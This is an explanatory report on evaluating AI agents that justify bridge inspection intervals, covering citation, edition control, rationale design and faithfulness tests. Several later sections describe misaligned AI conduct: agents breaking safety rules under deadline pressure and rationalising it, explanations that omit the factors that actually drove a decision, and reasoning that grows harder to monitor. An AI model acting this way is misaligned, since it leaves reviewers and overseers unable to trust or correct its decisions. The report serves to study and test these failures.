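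BridgeGuard's citation score only measures whether the agent names the right item. A reviewer also needs to know whether the clause applies to this bridge and whether the agent applied it correctly.

An agent can quote a clause accurately even when the clause doesn't apply. Federal rules tell agencies to calculate how much load a bridge can carry by following parts of a national manual. FHWA's *National Bridge Inspection Standards; Technical Correction* (2022) excludes the third paragraph of Article 6B.7.1 from those parts.

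BridgeGuard's citations have a milder version of this problem. BridgeGuard searches only the Coding Guide, which explains what a substructure rating of 4 means, but the current rule that one such rating makes the whole bridge structurally deficient comes from a 2017 regulation on performance measures. BridgeGuard also calls such a bridge non-compliant, although a poor rating describes the bridge's condition and doesn't by itself mean that anyone has broken the inspection rules.

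*Automating construction safety inspections using a multi-modal vision-language RAG framework* (Wang, Asadi Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether an AI system cites applicable rules. Their system, SiteShield, examines photographs of building sites, searches a code of practice from New South Wales, and writes a safety report with page references. The researchers manually identified the hazards in 25 photographs, then checked which regulations each report cited.

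Given only photographs, SiteShield cited 88% of the regulations it should have (its recall), but 43% of the regulations it cited did not apply (a precision of 57%). Two researchers with construction experience still rated these reports an average of 7.8 out of 10 for accuracy.

One photograph shows two workers on a scaffold, only one of whom is wearing a safety harness. SiteShield reported that both had harnesses. It correctly cited rules on high-visibility clothing and scaffold safety, added one on inspections and training that did not fit the scene, and missed the one on harnesses. The harness rule was available in the code, but SiteShield had misread the photograph.

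Adding an audio recording raised precision to 76% and recall to 96%, but the recordings contain spoken descriptions of the hazards. In the one for the scaffold photograph, the speaker says that neither worker has a high-visibility vest and only one has a harness. The better results therefore show how well SiteShield finds rules for hazards a person has already spotted.

Applying a clause correctly requires accurate facts and sound reasoning. For the river bridge, an agent could cite the 12-month limit, correctly report the scour rating of 3 and still recommend 24 months. Software can easily confirm that the clause exists, and can check the recommendation against its numerical limits if the recorded ratings are right. Checking for a hazard missing from the record or an exception in another document is harder to automate.

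### Which edition governs

Regulations sometimes require an older version of a standard. The eCFR's regulation on inspection procedures requires inspectors to follow a section of the *Manual for Bridge Evaluation*, published by the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO). A companion regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, adopts the manual's 2018 third edition with revisions from 2019 and 2020. GlobalSpec, an online catalogue of standards, lists further revisions dated January 2022. An agent that always chose the latest version would cite text that the regulation does not adopt.

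Web pages can also look more current than they are. FindLaw's copy of the same companion regulation, *Reference manuals*, is marked as last updated in January 2025 but still lists the manual's first edition, from 2008. Official texts can contain mistakes too. In 2022, FHWA corrected a reference that pointed to the wrong section of the inspection rules. An agency that had saved the earlier text would need to replace it, even though the rule's name and number had not changed.

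FHWA's Specifications for the National Bridge Inventory (SNBI) replace the Coding Guide on which BridgeGuard relies. *Implementation of the Specifications for the National Bridge Inventory* (Hartmann, 2022) set March 2025 as the last date for submitting data under the old guide. Submissions in 2026 and 2027 can combine converted records with newly collected ones, and agencies have until March 2028 to submit a complete, verified set in the new format. The old guide suited the 2023 data in BridgeGuard's test, but an agent working with 2026 records needs both documents and a way to identify which one each rating follows.

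According to FHWA, some items convert fully to the new specification, some only in part and some not at all. Where an old code could correspond to several new ones, the record gets a temporary code that someone has to resolve later. Item numbers also change. TxDOT explains that the superstructure rating moves from Item 59 to B.C.02.

Texas keeps the old fields for existing bridges alongside the new ones, but TxDOT's *Life after NBIS Updates and SNBI Implementation* warns that the old values may be unreliable if a bridge's condition has changed. Suppose a superstructure has an old rating of 6 under Item 59 and a new rating of 4 under B.C.02. An agent that applied the old guide to the old rating could call the bridge fair and cite a real definition, even though the latest inspection found it poor.

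Similarity search cannot resolve conflicts between outdated and current passages, because both may match the query equally well. Each chunk needs a label with its edition and effective dates, and each rating needs one with its inspection date and the specification used. The software can then remove outdated material before searching. If two current documents still disagree, the agent should cite both and leave the choice to the engineer responsible for the bridge.

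## Producing the rationale

Once an agent has the right clause and the current ratings, it must use them to set an inspection interval. The main design choice is whether the language model makes that decision or only explains it. A model that does both can act on one reason and write down another. If fixed rules make the decision, the model has a definite decision to explain, but flaws in the rules can make that decision wrong. Developers can also have the model propose an interval and use rules to check it.

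### The model decides and explains

Samsami and Khajehdehi left the decision to the model. Their software sends it one bridge's record at a time, along with passages retrieved from inspection guidance. The record includes the three condition ratings, years of construction and any reconstruction, daily traffic, share of trucks, structure type, deck type, deck protection and a code for vulnerability to scour. The model returns a priority score from 0 to 100, an inspection interval relative to the usual 24 months, and a rationale that has to name the factors behind the recommendation and refer to the governing standard. Software then sorts the scores into high, medium and low tiers for asset managers.

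Samsami and Khajehdehi considered asking the model to rank the whole inventory in one pass, but rejected the idea because it doesn't scale to thousands of bridges and wouldn't produce a rationale traceable to a particular bridge. With one call per bridge, an agency can store exactly what the model received and returned for each one. If a record is wrong, the agency can correct it and rerun that bridge without affecting the others.

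The drawback is that the model never compares one bridge with another. It has no fixed scale that defines a score of 62, and its rationale can explain why a bridge deserves attention but not why it ranks above the next one. A licensed bridge engineer who reviewed a sample of the rationales noticed that the agent set inconsistent intervals for similar bridges, a natural result of making thousands of separate judgments. Including a few reference bridges with agreed scores in every prompt might help, though someone would have to test that.

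The rationale also can't use facts missing from the record. The inputs that Samsami and Khajehdehi list include no earlier ratings, so the agent couldn't distinguish a deck that had been rated 5 for ten years from one that had just dropped from 7 to 5. A model can easily fill that gap with a phrase like "ongoing deterioration", which sounds reasonable for almost any old bridge.

A more basic problem is that nothing ties the rationale to the score. An engineer can break down a formula's score of 43 into points for condition, age and traffic, but a model's score of 72 has no such breakdown. Asking the model why it didn't choose 65 only produces more text. Samsami and Khajehdehi don't name the model they used or report repeat runs, so it isn't clear how much a bridge's score would change on a second run.

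In return, the agency gets flexibility, because a model can respond to a combination of facts that nobody wrote a rule for. But the model may give a fact too little weight even when it is in the prompt. The agent received each bridge's scour code, yet the reviewing engineer's most frequent complaint was that the agent took scour too lightly.

### Rules decide and the model explains

Offshore oil operators face a similar need to explain decisions. A floating production, storage and offloading vessel (FPSO) transfers crude oil from its stern to the bow of a shuttle tanker, which must hold position close behind. Tankers struck FPSOs or storage vessels five times between 1996 and 2000, according to Ren's *A skill-enhanced retrieval-augmented generation expert system framework for offshore accident analysis* (July 2026). Engineers have built expert systems that use hundreds of if-then rules to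 assess this risk. An auditor can learn very little from the output, which is sometimes just a string of rule codes followed by the word "poor".

*Grounded expert systems for offshore safety* (Ren, Jenkinson and Tobora, 2026) proposes using rules to make decisions and a language model only to explain them. Before the system goes into use, developers convert the technical rules into plain-language entries and index them. When the system makes a decision, software uses a label to look up the exact rule that triggered it, which avoids the near matches that a similarity search could return. The model then turns that rule into a formal explanation.

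This design makes a faithful rationale much easier to produce, because the developers know which rule determined the decision. The model can still leave out one of the rule's conditions or add a reason that isn't in the rule. Printing the original rule beside the explanation would let a reviewer spot either mistake.

It gets harder when several rules apply at once. Many of these expert systems use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. One of the rule templates in Ren's system combines the corrosion rate with whether an inspection is overdue, and has a weight of 0.95. Suppose the evidence fits "high corrosion" to a degree of 0.8 and "overdue" to a degree of 0.6. Taking the smaller number, as is usual when both conditions must hold, gives the template a firing strength of 0.6. The system then multiplies this by the weight:

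weighted strength = weight × firing strength = 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57

Suppose another template, about fatigue cracks, has a weight of 0.96 and fires at 0.3, for a weighted strength of about 0.29. The final risk score combines the results of both templates. A rationale that described only the corrosion template would be accurate but incomplete, so the software has to pass the model every rule that fired and how strongly each one fired.

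Rules also go out of date. Ren notes that a conventional rule base stays the same until someone revises it, even when regulations and accident patterns change. A model could then write a clear explanation of an obsolete rule. To make updates easier, Ren compresses 245 rules into 12 weighted templates, grouped into five modules that experts can revise separately. The compressed system's results correlated at 0.987 with the original expert assessments. In one trial update, the expert panel approved five of six proposed weight changes. Ren presents this as evidence that the system is maintainable, not that it assesses risk better than the old one. The templates are harder to put into words than ordinary rules, because they compute a risk level instead of stating one.

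In Ren's system, the language model extracts evidence from documents but makes no risk decisions. If it misreads a corrosion report, the system will apply its rules correctly to a wrong fact. Ren requires the model to use only the retrieved text and to cite a source for every fact, and has experts check the extracted evidence before the system applies the rules.

An agency could apply the same approach to bridges by using the rule-based index to set the priority score and a model to explain how much each factor contributed. Samsami and Khajehdehi did not try this, but the ranking would probably be no worse, since the index did at least as well as the agent in their test.

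However, the index has no term for scour. The river bridge with good ratings and a scour rating of 3 would get an unremarkable score, and a faithful explanation of that score would not mention scour. The agency would need to add the federal interval limits as separate rules and give engineers a way to raise concerns that none of the rules cover.

### Writing from an evidence packet

*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's Condition Insight Agent, which helps maintenance staff decide which pumps, motors and other equipment need attention. Ordinary software first assembles an evidence packet for each piece of equipment. The packet contains equipment details, summaries of work orders and meter readings, alerts, health scores and a list of ways the equipment could fail. The language model receives this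 packet instead of the raw readings.

The software summarises each type of meter differently. For a meter that counts running hours, it looks at the increase since the previous reading and treats an increase as normal if it falls within

mean increase ± k × standard deviation

where k sets how wide the normal band is. Suppose a pump usually runs 100 hours a week, with a standard deviation of 10 hours. If k is 3, anything from 70 to 130 hours is normal, and a week of 150 hours goes into the packet as an anomaly. If the total goes down, the software records that someone has reset the meter.

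The list of possible failures comes from a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers set out how each component can fail and what would happen if it did. The software has to connect these entries to work orders that maintenance staff wrote in their own words. It converts both into embeddings and finds the set of matches, T, that minimises

C·T − εH(T) + ρ₁KL(T1, w) + ρ₂KL(Tᵀ1, m)

T is a table of how strongly each work order matches each failure mechanism. The first term is the total penalty for the matches, which rises with the difference in meaning. The second rewards spreading the matches out. The last two penalize leaving work orders (w) or failure mechanisms (m) unmatched but don't forbid it, because some work orders, such as one to repaint a cabinet, have nothing to do with a failure.

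O'Donncha and colleagues emphasise that this stage is deterministic, so the same data always give the same packet. That makes it easy to audit, but the packet can still be wrong. If the software matches a work order to the wrong failure mechanism, it will do so every time. The model may then explain the wrong fault convincingly, because its instructions confine it to the evidence and failures in the packet.

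The model uses the packet to write an explanation, a short list of findings and a list of recommendations, and to assign the asset to one of three categories: normal, needs attention or not enough data. A separate program assigns its own category by applying explicit rules to the same evidence, such as open or delayed work orders, emergency repairs and meter anomalies. When the two categories differ, the developers treat the mismatch as a sign of a reasoning error and use it to refine the prompt.

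O'Donncha and colleagues compared two prompts. In the naive prompt, they asked only for a summary of the asset's condition. In the constrained prompt, they included the rules for choosing a category and told the model to stay within the evidence and the listed failures.

| | Naive prompt | Constrained prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the rules, limited evidence | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Agreement with the rules, full evidence | 0.70 | 0.89 or 0.91 |
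| Unsupported statements, full evidence | 0.3% | 0.2% or 0.8% |
| Average number of findings, full evidence | 4.9 | 3.3 |

Two cells have two figures because the paper's table and text disagree. The agreement figures differ only slightly. The study doesn't settle whether the constrained prompt reduced or increased unsupported statements, because the answer depends on which figure is correct.

The rise in agreement from about 0.7 to 0.9 is large, but the constrained prompt included the rules that the researchers then used to grade the model. The result shows that the model follows the rules better when it has them, not that the model or the rules correctly identified which equipment was about to fail. At an agreement of 0.89, if a deployment has roughly 1,500 assets, the model would contradict the rules on about 165 of them. An agency that trusts its rules can use their category directly and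 treat each disagreement as a warning that the model may have misread the evidence.

The figures for unsupported statements come from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which scored each statement from 1 to 3 for how well the packet supported it. Only a 1 counted as unsupported, so a statement that went partly beyond the evidence could score a 2 and not be counted. The judge relied on the same packet as the agent, so it couldn't detect errors in the packet. It measured completeness by comparing the number of findings with the expected number, which is a poor way to tell whether an important finding was missing. This limitation matters because the constrained prompt cut the average number of findings by about a third.

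The main practical benefit may be speed. Maintenance staff told O'Donncha and colleagues that collecting and reconciling the data for one asset takes 20 to 30 minutes, while the agent takes 15 to 30 seconds. Someone still has to check the result, so the real saving is smaller, but staff could review many more assets.

### Typed outputs and validators

Checking the model's category against a set of rules covers only one part of what it writes. The rest is free text, where a model can cite a real source for a claim the source doesn't establish. Hildebrandt (2026) writes in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, a paper for the PSAM 18 safety conference, that "retrieval supplies material, but it does not control the use of that material".

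Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to make mistakes in situations such as a nuclear plant emergency. An analyst might need to judge whether control-room staff would recognise a ruptured tube in a steam generator. A general manual covers how staffing affects the chance of an error, but not how many people are on shift at a particular plant. A model given only the manual could still write a confident paragraph about that plant's staffing.

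Hildebrandt's solution is to replace the paragraph with typed outputs, which are small records whose fields accept only certain kinds of content. The model works through the analysis one step at a time, and each step has required inputs, permitted sources, a required output and a stopping condition. A validator, an ordinary program that checks the record, can reject a rating that has no evidence attached.

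Each claim also has a status: unsupported, sourced, needing an analyst's judgment, approved or rejected by a reviewer, or not applicable. This lets the model mark a gap instead of filling it with vague prose. In the steam generator example, the question of whether staff would understand what they were seeing is marked as needing a reviewer's judgment, because general knowledge of similar reactors isn't enough to answer it.

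The same idea would suit bridge inspection:

| Field | What a validator can check | What an engineer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | It is within the limit for the recorded ratings | Whether to inspect sooner |
| Evidence | Each rating matches the record and has a date | Whether the rating is right and whether a relevant fact is absent |
| Clause | It exists in the edition in force | Whether it applies to this bridge |
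| Missing information | Every blank in the record appears here | Whether the record has a field for what matters |

These checks would catch a 48-month interval for the river bridge if its scour rating was in the record, but not a scour hole that no inspector had noticed. Hildebrandt acknowledges that software can confirm that an evidence field contains something, but not that the evidence is good enough. A complete form may even make a weak analysis look more thorough than it is.

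Hildebrandt gives a worked example but no experiment, so the paper has no results showing how many errors typed outputs prevent. It sensibly suggests testing a model by removing a document that the analysis needs and checking whether the model reports the gap or writes the analysis without mentioning it. An agency could run this test by deleting the scour rating from a few bridge records.

### Adding more agents

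Some developers assign parts of the work to separate agents. Hildebrandt suggests having one agent draft the analysis and another look for claims without sources, but warns that agents built on the same model may share its blind spots. Their agreement could then create false confidence.

*HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) uses several agents to forecast hazards at U.S. Department of Energy sites. The agents summarise a work plan, search 65,107 safety documents for similar events, identify possible failures, match hazards to safety controls and policies, and compile a report. GPT-4 scored 20 of these reports from 1 to 5. They averaged 5.0 for accuracy but 3.0 for both completeness and specificity, because they covered the major hazards but missed some site-specific ones.

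The accuracy score doesn't confirm that retrieval prevents unsupported claims, although Das and colleagues say it does. GPT-4 compared each report with its work plan, which can't confirm what happened in a past incident. The averages for all five criteria were also whole numbers, so GPT-4 may have given nearly every report the same marks. The low completeness score is more useful, because a missing hazard is the kind of error readers are least likely to notice.

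*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent System for Bridge Operation and Maintenance* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a multi-agent system on 3,492 instructions. The system's written reasoning scored 95% for similarity to text written by people. This score is weak evidence that the reasoning was correct, because changing "24 months" to "48 months" in a long explanation would barely affect its similarity score.

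### A rationale for bridge 4582

Bridge 4582, one of the ten example bridges in the Connecticut study, can illustrate what a good rationale needs. In 2021, it had a deck rating of 4 and ratings of 5 for its superstructure and substructure. It was 87 years old and carried 385 vehicles a day. The rule-based index scored it 43, the statistical learner 14 and the agent 72. Samsami and Khajehdehi publish the agent's score but not its interval or rationale, so the two rationales below are illustrative. Both rationales recommend a 24-month interval and differ only in how they justify it.

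A weak rationale might read:

> Bridge 4582 is high priority, with a score of 72. It is 87 years old, its deck is in poor condition, and its superstructure and substructure show signs of ageing. The recommended inspection interval is 24 months, in line with the National Bridge Inspection Standards, with continued monitoring.

Nothing here is clearly false, and the recommendation is within the federal limits. But the paragraph would seem just as plausible with a 48-month interval, which the limits rule out. It names the standard without saying what the standard requires. It also leaves out the light traffic, the only fact in the record that counts against a high priority.

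A strong rationale gives the reader enough to check the recommendation:

| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Decision | Inspect within 24 months of the last routine inspection. Priority score: 72. |
| Evidence | 2021 ratings: deck 4, superstructure 5, substructure 5. Age: 87 years. Traffic: 385 vehicles a day. |
| Clause | 23 CFR 650.311(a)(1). The default limit is 24 months. It falls to 12 if a main component or the scour condition is rated 3 or lower. An extension to 48 requires ratings of 6 or higher, among other conditions. |
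| Inference | All three ratings are below 6, so the interval cannot be extended. None is 3 or lower, so they do not require 12 months. The priority is high because the deck is already poor. Light traffic means that a failure would affect fewer people. |
| Missing information | Scour condition, or confirmation that the bridge does not cross water. Date of the last inspection. Earlier ratings, repairs and the defects behind the deck rating. |
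| What would change the decision | A rating of 3 or lower for any main component or for scour would cap the interval at 12 months. Signs that the deck is getting worse could also justify an earlier inspection. Repairing the deck alone would not allow 48 months, because the other two ratings are 5. |

If someone changed the interval in this version to 48 months, the decision would contradict the inference, and a reader could see the mistake without knowing the bridge. A validator could also compare the ratings with the record and the interval with the limits.

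The missing scour condition rating matters because the 12-month limit depends on it. The agent received the Item 113 code, which covers scour vulnerability. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers lists the two as separate items in its own inspection rules. A rationale that confused the two could cite the right clause and still get the interval wrong.

The example applies current limits to old ratings, which an agency shouldn't do when setting a real interval. The Federal Highway Administration reviews state inspection programmes against the 2022 rule, using the guidance in its *National Bridge Inspection Program (NBIP) Metrics* (2026). A rationale written now should use the latest ratings and the new item numbers. The deck rating, formerly Item 58, is now B.C.01.

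The scores also need explaining. The agent gave this bridge 72 and the index gave it 43, but the two methods use their scales differently, and both put it at the top of the ten examples. The learner's result was different, since its score of 14 was among its lowest. It was trained to predict further decline, and the deck kept its rating through 2025. A score of 72 was therefore too high if the agency wants to find bridges that are about to get worse, but it is easier to defend if the agency wants to keep a close watch on bridges that are already poor. The rationale should make clear which of these two purposes the priority score serves.

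Even the strong version doesn't explain why the score is 72 rather than 65. Its reasons were chosen to fit an existing score, and a model that produces a score before writing its rationale could likewise generate reasons to fit it.

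## Checking that the stated reasons drive the decision

Suppose an agent gives a bridge a priority score of 72 and explains that the bridge is 87 years old and has a deck in poor condition. A reviewer who knows that the owner rebuilt most of the bridge in 2010 corrects the age and runs the agent again. If age contributed to the score, the score should fall. If it stays at 72, age probably didn't contribute, and the correction has only made the explanation more accurate.

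A reviewer who can't rerun the agent may do more harm by lowering the score by hand, which would be a mistake if the deck rating alone had produced the 72. Developers who saw many such corrections might tell the agent to give age less weight, which wouldn't fix the factor that was actually distorting the scores.

Language models learn to write explanations like the ones people write, but that training doesn't guarantee that an explanation describes how the model arrived at a score. Asking for the reasons before the score doesn't guarantee it either, because the model may already favour one answer when it starts to write. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects how the model decided, from causal faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on the reasoning text. An explanation could accurately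 describe the model's reasons and still have no effect on its answer.

### Five tests

An agency can test a rationale without seeing inside the model, as long as it can run the agent on altered cases.

In the basic test, the tester copies a real record, changes one field, runs both versions in separate sessions, and compares the scores, intervals and rationales. If the decision changes, a faithful rationale should mention that field. A rationale that listed every field would always pass, so a stricter version measures whether rationales mention influential fields more often than unimportant ones.

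In a second test, the tester takes the factor that the rationale gives as decisive, replaces it with a harmless value and checks whether the decision changes. *Position* (2026) describes this approach for reasoning traces. The tester can also ask the agent what change would reverse its decision and then make that change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) recommends testing the changed case in a new session, because a model with its earlier answer in context may be biased towards it.

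Running the same case repeatedly shows how much the agent's score varies without any edits. If its score for one bridge ranges from 62 to 72 over ten runs, a ten-point rise after an edit is weak evidence that the edit had an effect.

The tester can also compare two real assets that are nearly identical, such as bridges that differ only in traffic. This avoids the odd combinations of features that editing can create, though few bridges match closely enough.

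The last test is to change the retrieved clause. The tester could make the federal 12-month limit apply to ratings of 4 or lower, then give the agent a bridge whose lowest rating is 4. An agent that relies on the supplied text should shorten the interval. One that still recommends 24 months may be relying on what it learned in training, even if it cites the clause.

A model may also reject a doctored clause because it recognises the error. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how models handled source texts that conflicted with their own views. In 65% of cases, Claude Sonnet argued in its reasoning trace that the source was misinformation before departing from it. When GPT-4o departed from a source, its trace usually discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. Rejecting a bad clause can be sensible, but a reviewer needs to know that it happened.

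### Changing the scour code on 50 bridges

The Connecticut agent would be a good candidate for the first test. The reviewing engineer thought it gave scour too little weight, and its scores closely tracked an index that has no scour term. Both suggest that the scour code had little influence, but Samsami and Khajehdehi do not report changing the scour code to test this.

Suppose an agency takes 50 bridges over water with an Item 113 code of 8, which means that the foundations are stable. It changes each code to 3, which means that the bridge is scour critical, and leaves everything else alone. A code of 2 would be a worse choice, because the guide would then require a matching change to the substructure rating. The agency has already found that scores rarely vary by more than five points between identical runs, so it counts only larger changes. These results are invented:

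| | Rationale gives scour as a reason | Rationale doesn't mention scour |
|---|---|---|
| Score rose by more than 5 points | 18 | 9 |
| Score did not | 14 | 9 |

For 18 bridges, the score rose and the rationale gave scour as a reason, as a faithful rationale should.

In nine cases, the score rose but the rationale didn't mention scour. Only the code had changed, so it almost certainly caused most of these rises. A reviewer would attribute the high score to whatever the rationale did mention, such as age, and might lower the score for that reason.

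For 14, the rationale gave scour as a reason although the score barely moved. These could be the most dangerous cases, because a reviewer worried about scour will see it mentioned and assume the agent has allowed for it. The rationale may still be accurate, though, because a score already near 100 has little room to rise, and a small effect may not show if the agent uses only a few different scores. The tester should also check whether the recommended interval changed.

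For the remaining nine, neither the score nor the rationale changed. The rationale matches the decision, but the agent has ignored a critical scour code. That is an engineering fault, and the agency should fix it with a rule or a better prompt.

The rationale mentioned scour for 67% of the bridges whose scores rose and 61% of those whose scores didn't. The correlation between mentioning scour and a rise in score is only 0.06, so a mention of scour is almost useless for telling whether scour affected the score.

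No score fell by more than five points. If the code had no effect, rises and falls of that size should be about equally common, and even six rises with no falls would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. With twenty-seven rises and no falls, there is no real doubt that scour affects the scores.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used the same kind of comparison to find factors that influence decisions without appearing in the model's reasoning. They counted a factor as mentioned only if the model used it to justify the decision or explicitly dismissed it, not if the model just repeated it from the application. In one test, they added a sentence about religion to loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped.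 In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as acceptable in the other.

Arcuschin and colleagues flag a factor if the model mentions it in no more than 30% of flipped cases. In the invented test, the model mentions scour in 67% of flipped cases, so their rule would not flag it. An agency would want a much stricter threshold for a factor that can make a bridge collapse.

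### How well explanations predict decisions

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover. Most pairs were real records that differed in at most two features. Other language models predicted the second decision, with and without the explanation of the first. The measure was

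normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it eliminates a third of the errors, for a gain of 0.33. The models' gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so their explanations carried information about how they decide.

However, explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer were almost as useful. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 0.36 with the models' own explanations and 0.32 with those from other models. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves, but most of the benefit came from having any sensible explanation of the answer.

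Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the second case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. Some prediction failures are due to random variation. Qwen3-32B's answers varied between runs, so even a perfect predictor could have reached a gain of only 0.78 for that model.

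Averages can also hide serious omissions in individual cases. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a medical question on which Claude's explanations often left out the two most influential factors, the patient's living conditions and medical history. They always mentioned the physical examination, which had little effect on the answer.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested causal faithfulness by checking whether each reasoning step was necessary for the answer. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. In o4-mini, which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train to reason, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on medical questions. An unnecessary step can still be true, since other steps may support the same answer. But an agency can't assume that a model that depends on its reasoning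 in mathematics will also do so when inspecting a bridge.

### Can people read the reasoning trace?

Reading the trace would be much quicker than running experiments. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. A trace may well reveal that a model is planning to cheat, but it is harder to work out which steps in the trace influenced the rest.

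Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people could tell which earlier sentences in a model's reasoning influenced a later one. They used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple maths problems. They removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the removed one. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each asking which of four earlier sentences had influenced a marked one.

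Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Nobody reached 50%, and spending longer on a question didn't help. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was correct only 40% of the time according to the body of the paper, or 42% according to its abstract.

The result is about what the model writes next rather than why it gave its final answer. In one question, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing it changed how the model began its next sentence. A reader looking for mathematical reasons would ignore that remark, and the problems were so easy that the model would probably have reached the same answer without it.

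Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a reasoning trace influenced the model's answer. At each step, they had the model finish the problem 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one trace, a sentence about checking the problem setup made no difference, while a similar one about checking a coordinate raised the rate from about 52% to 94%. Language models used to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. The traces came from small models working on maths problems, so the results may not carry over to larger models. The results are still evidence against using an LLM judge in place of input-change tests.

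Newer models may also be harder to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

### What makes a model look for safety evidence

An inspection agent also has to recognise when to look for more information. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, September 2026) compared the reasons models gave for this choice with what affected it. Each model had to decide whether to launch a system, such as a hospital tool or a fraud detector, immediately or inspect safety evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150 and a cancelled launch earned nothing. The scenarios varied the probability of a problem, its severity and the cost of inspecting.

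| Share of runs in which the model inspected | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 96% | 72% | 68% | 48% |
| Severity raised from negligible to high | 85% to nearly 100% | 51% to 98% | 39% to nearly 100% | 15% to 89% |
| Probability raised from 10% to 70% | Nearly 100% throughout | 60% to 81% | 60% to 74% | 40% to 53% |
| Cost raised from 0 to 60 points | 100% to 72% | 100% to 32% | 100% to 33% | 100% to 18% |

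The cost figures come from a separate set of 50 scenarios, some of which Tafveez chose because they had produced few inspections before. Even so, severity and cost clearly had large effects, while probability had a much smaller one. Yet at least 92% of the models' rationales used expected-value reasoning, which weights the payoff of each outcome by its probability.

A short calculation shows how much probability should matter. Let p be the probability of a problem and c the cost of inspecting. If every problem would cause a failure, and finding it would lead the model to cancel the launch, the expected values are

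launch now: 100(1 − p) − 150p

inspect first: 100(1 − p) − c

Inspecting is better when c is less than 150p, so it is worth up to 15 points at a probability of 10% and up to 105 points at 70%. A model that followed this calculation would give up 30 or 60 points to inspect at 70%, but not at 10%. But many of the problems in the study were too minor to cause a failure, and probability should matter less for those, so part of the weak overall effect is reasonable.

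Tafveez also changed one factor at a time in cases where a model had skipped the inspection. Removing the cost made the models inspect in 91% to 100% of cases, and they nearly always mentioned the change. Raising the probability to 70% changed only 9% of o3's decisions, 19% of GPT-5.5's and 30% of Sonnet's, compared with 66% of Opus's. Sonnet nonetheless mentioned the higher probability in more than 90% of its rationales. In the scour table, most of those cases would fall in the cell where the rationale mentions a factor but the decision doesn't change.

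The opposite mismatch appeared when Tafveez changed how the evidence was presented, replacing a mention of general background records with a named report that the model could look for. This changed 48% to 80% of decisions, but the rationales mentioned it in only 20% to 68% of cases. Numbers are easier to mention than changes in wording, and the cases were near the point where a model might decide either way. For a bridge agent, the layout of the record is worth testing as well as its contents.

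### Rationalising under pressure

Pressure to finish a task can also change the decision and the explanation. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave agents tasks that conflicted with safety rules. In one, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without a flight. After finding that every train would arrive too late, it decided to book a flight as an exception because the trip was urgent. When the trip was not urgent, it reported that no permitted route was available.

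Under high pressure, the share of safety checks that GPT-4o passed fell from 0.711 to 0.545, while its task success rate, which included goals reached by breaking a rule, rose from 0.609 to 0.690. Asking GPT-4o to review its plan for violations didn't help, as its safety score under pressure was 0.529 and its justifications for breaking rules became slightly more elaborate, according to an LLM judge. These models are old by late 2026, and the judge was GPT-4o itself, so the size of the effect in current agents is uncertain.

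The Tokyo explanation may be faithful. The agent said that it was breaking the rule and gave urgency as the reason, so a reviewer could easily object. It would be harder to catch a bridge agent that postponed an inspection because the schedule was full but wrote only that the deck was stable. An agency can test for this by giving the agent the same records with and without a note that the schedule is full. If the interval is longer with the note and the rationale gives only engineering reasons, the rationale has left out the reason for the longer interval.

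### When a checkable argument is enough

A rationale doesn't always have to report what caused the decision. A reviewer can treat it like a mathematical proof, which is valid however its author came up with the idea. For example, BridgeGuard, the compliance agent that Darji and Darji built, can justify flagging a bridge by citing its substructure rating of 2, which is below the threshold of 4. Anyone with the inspection report and the rule can confirm that.

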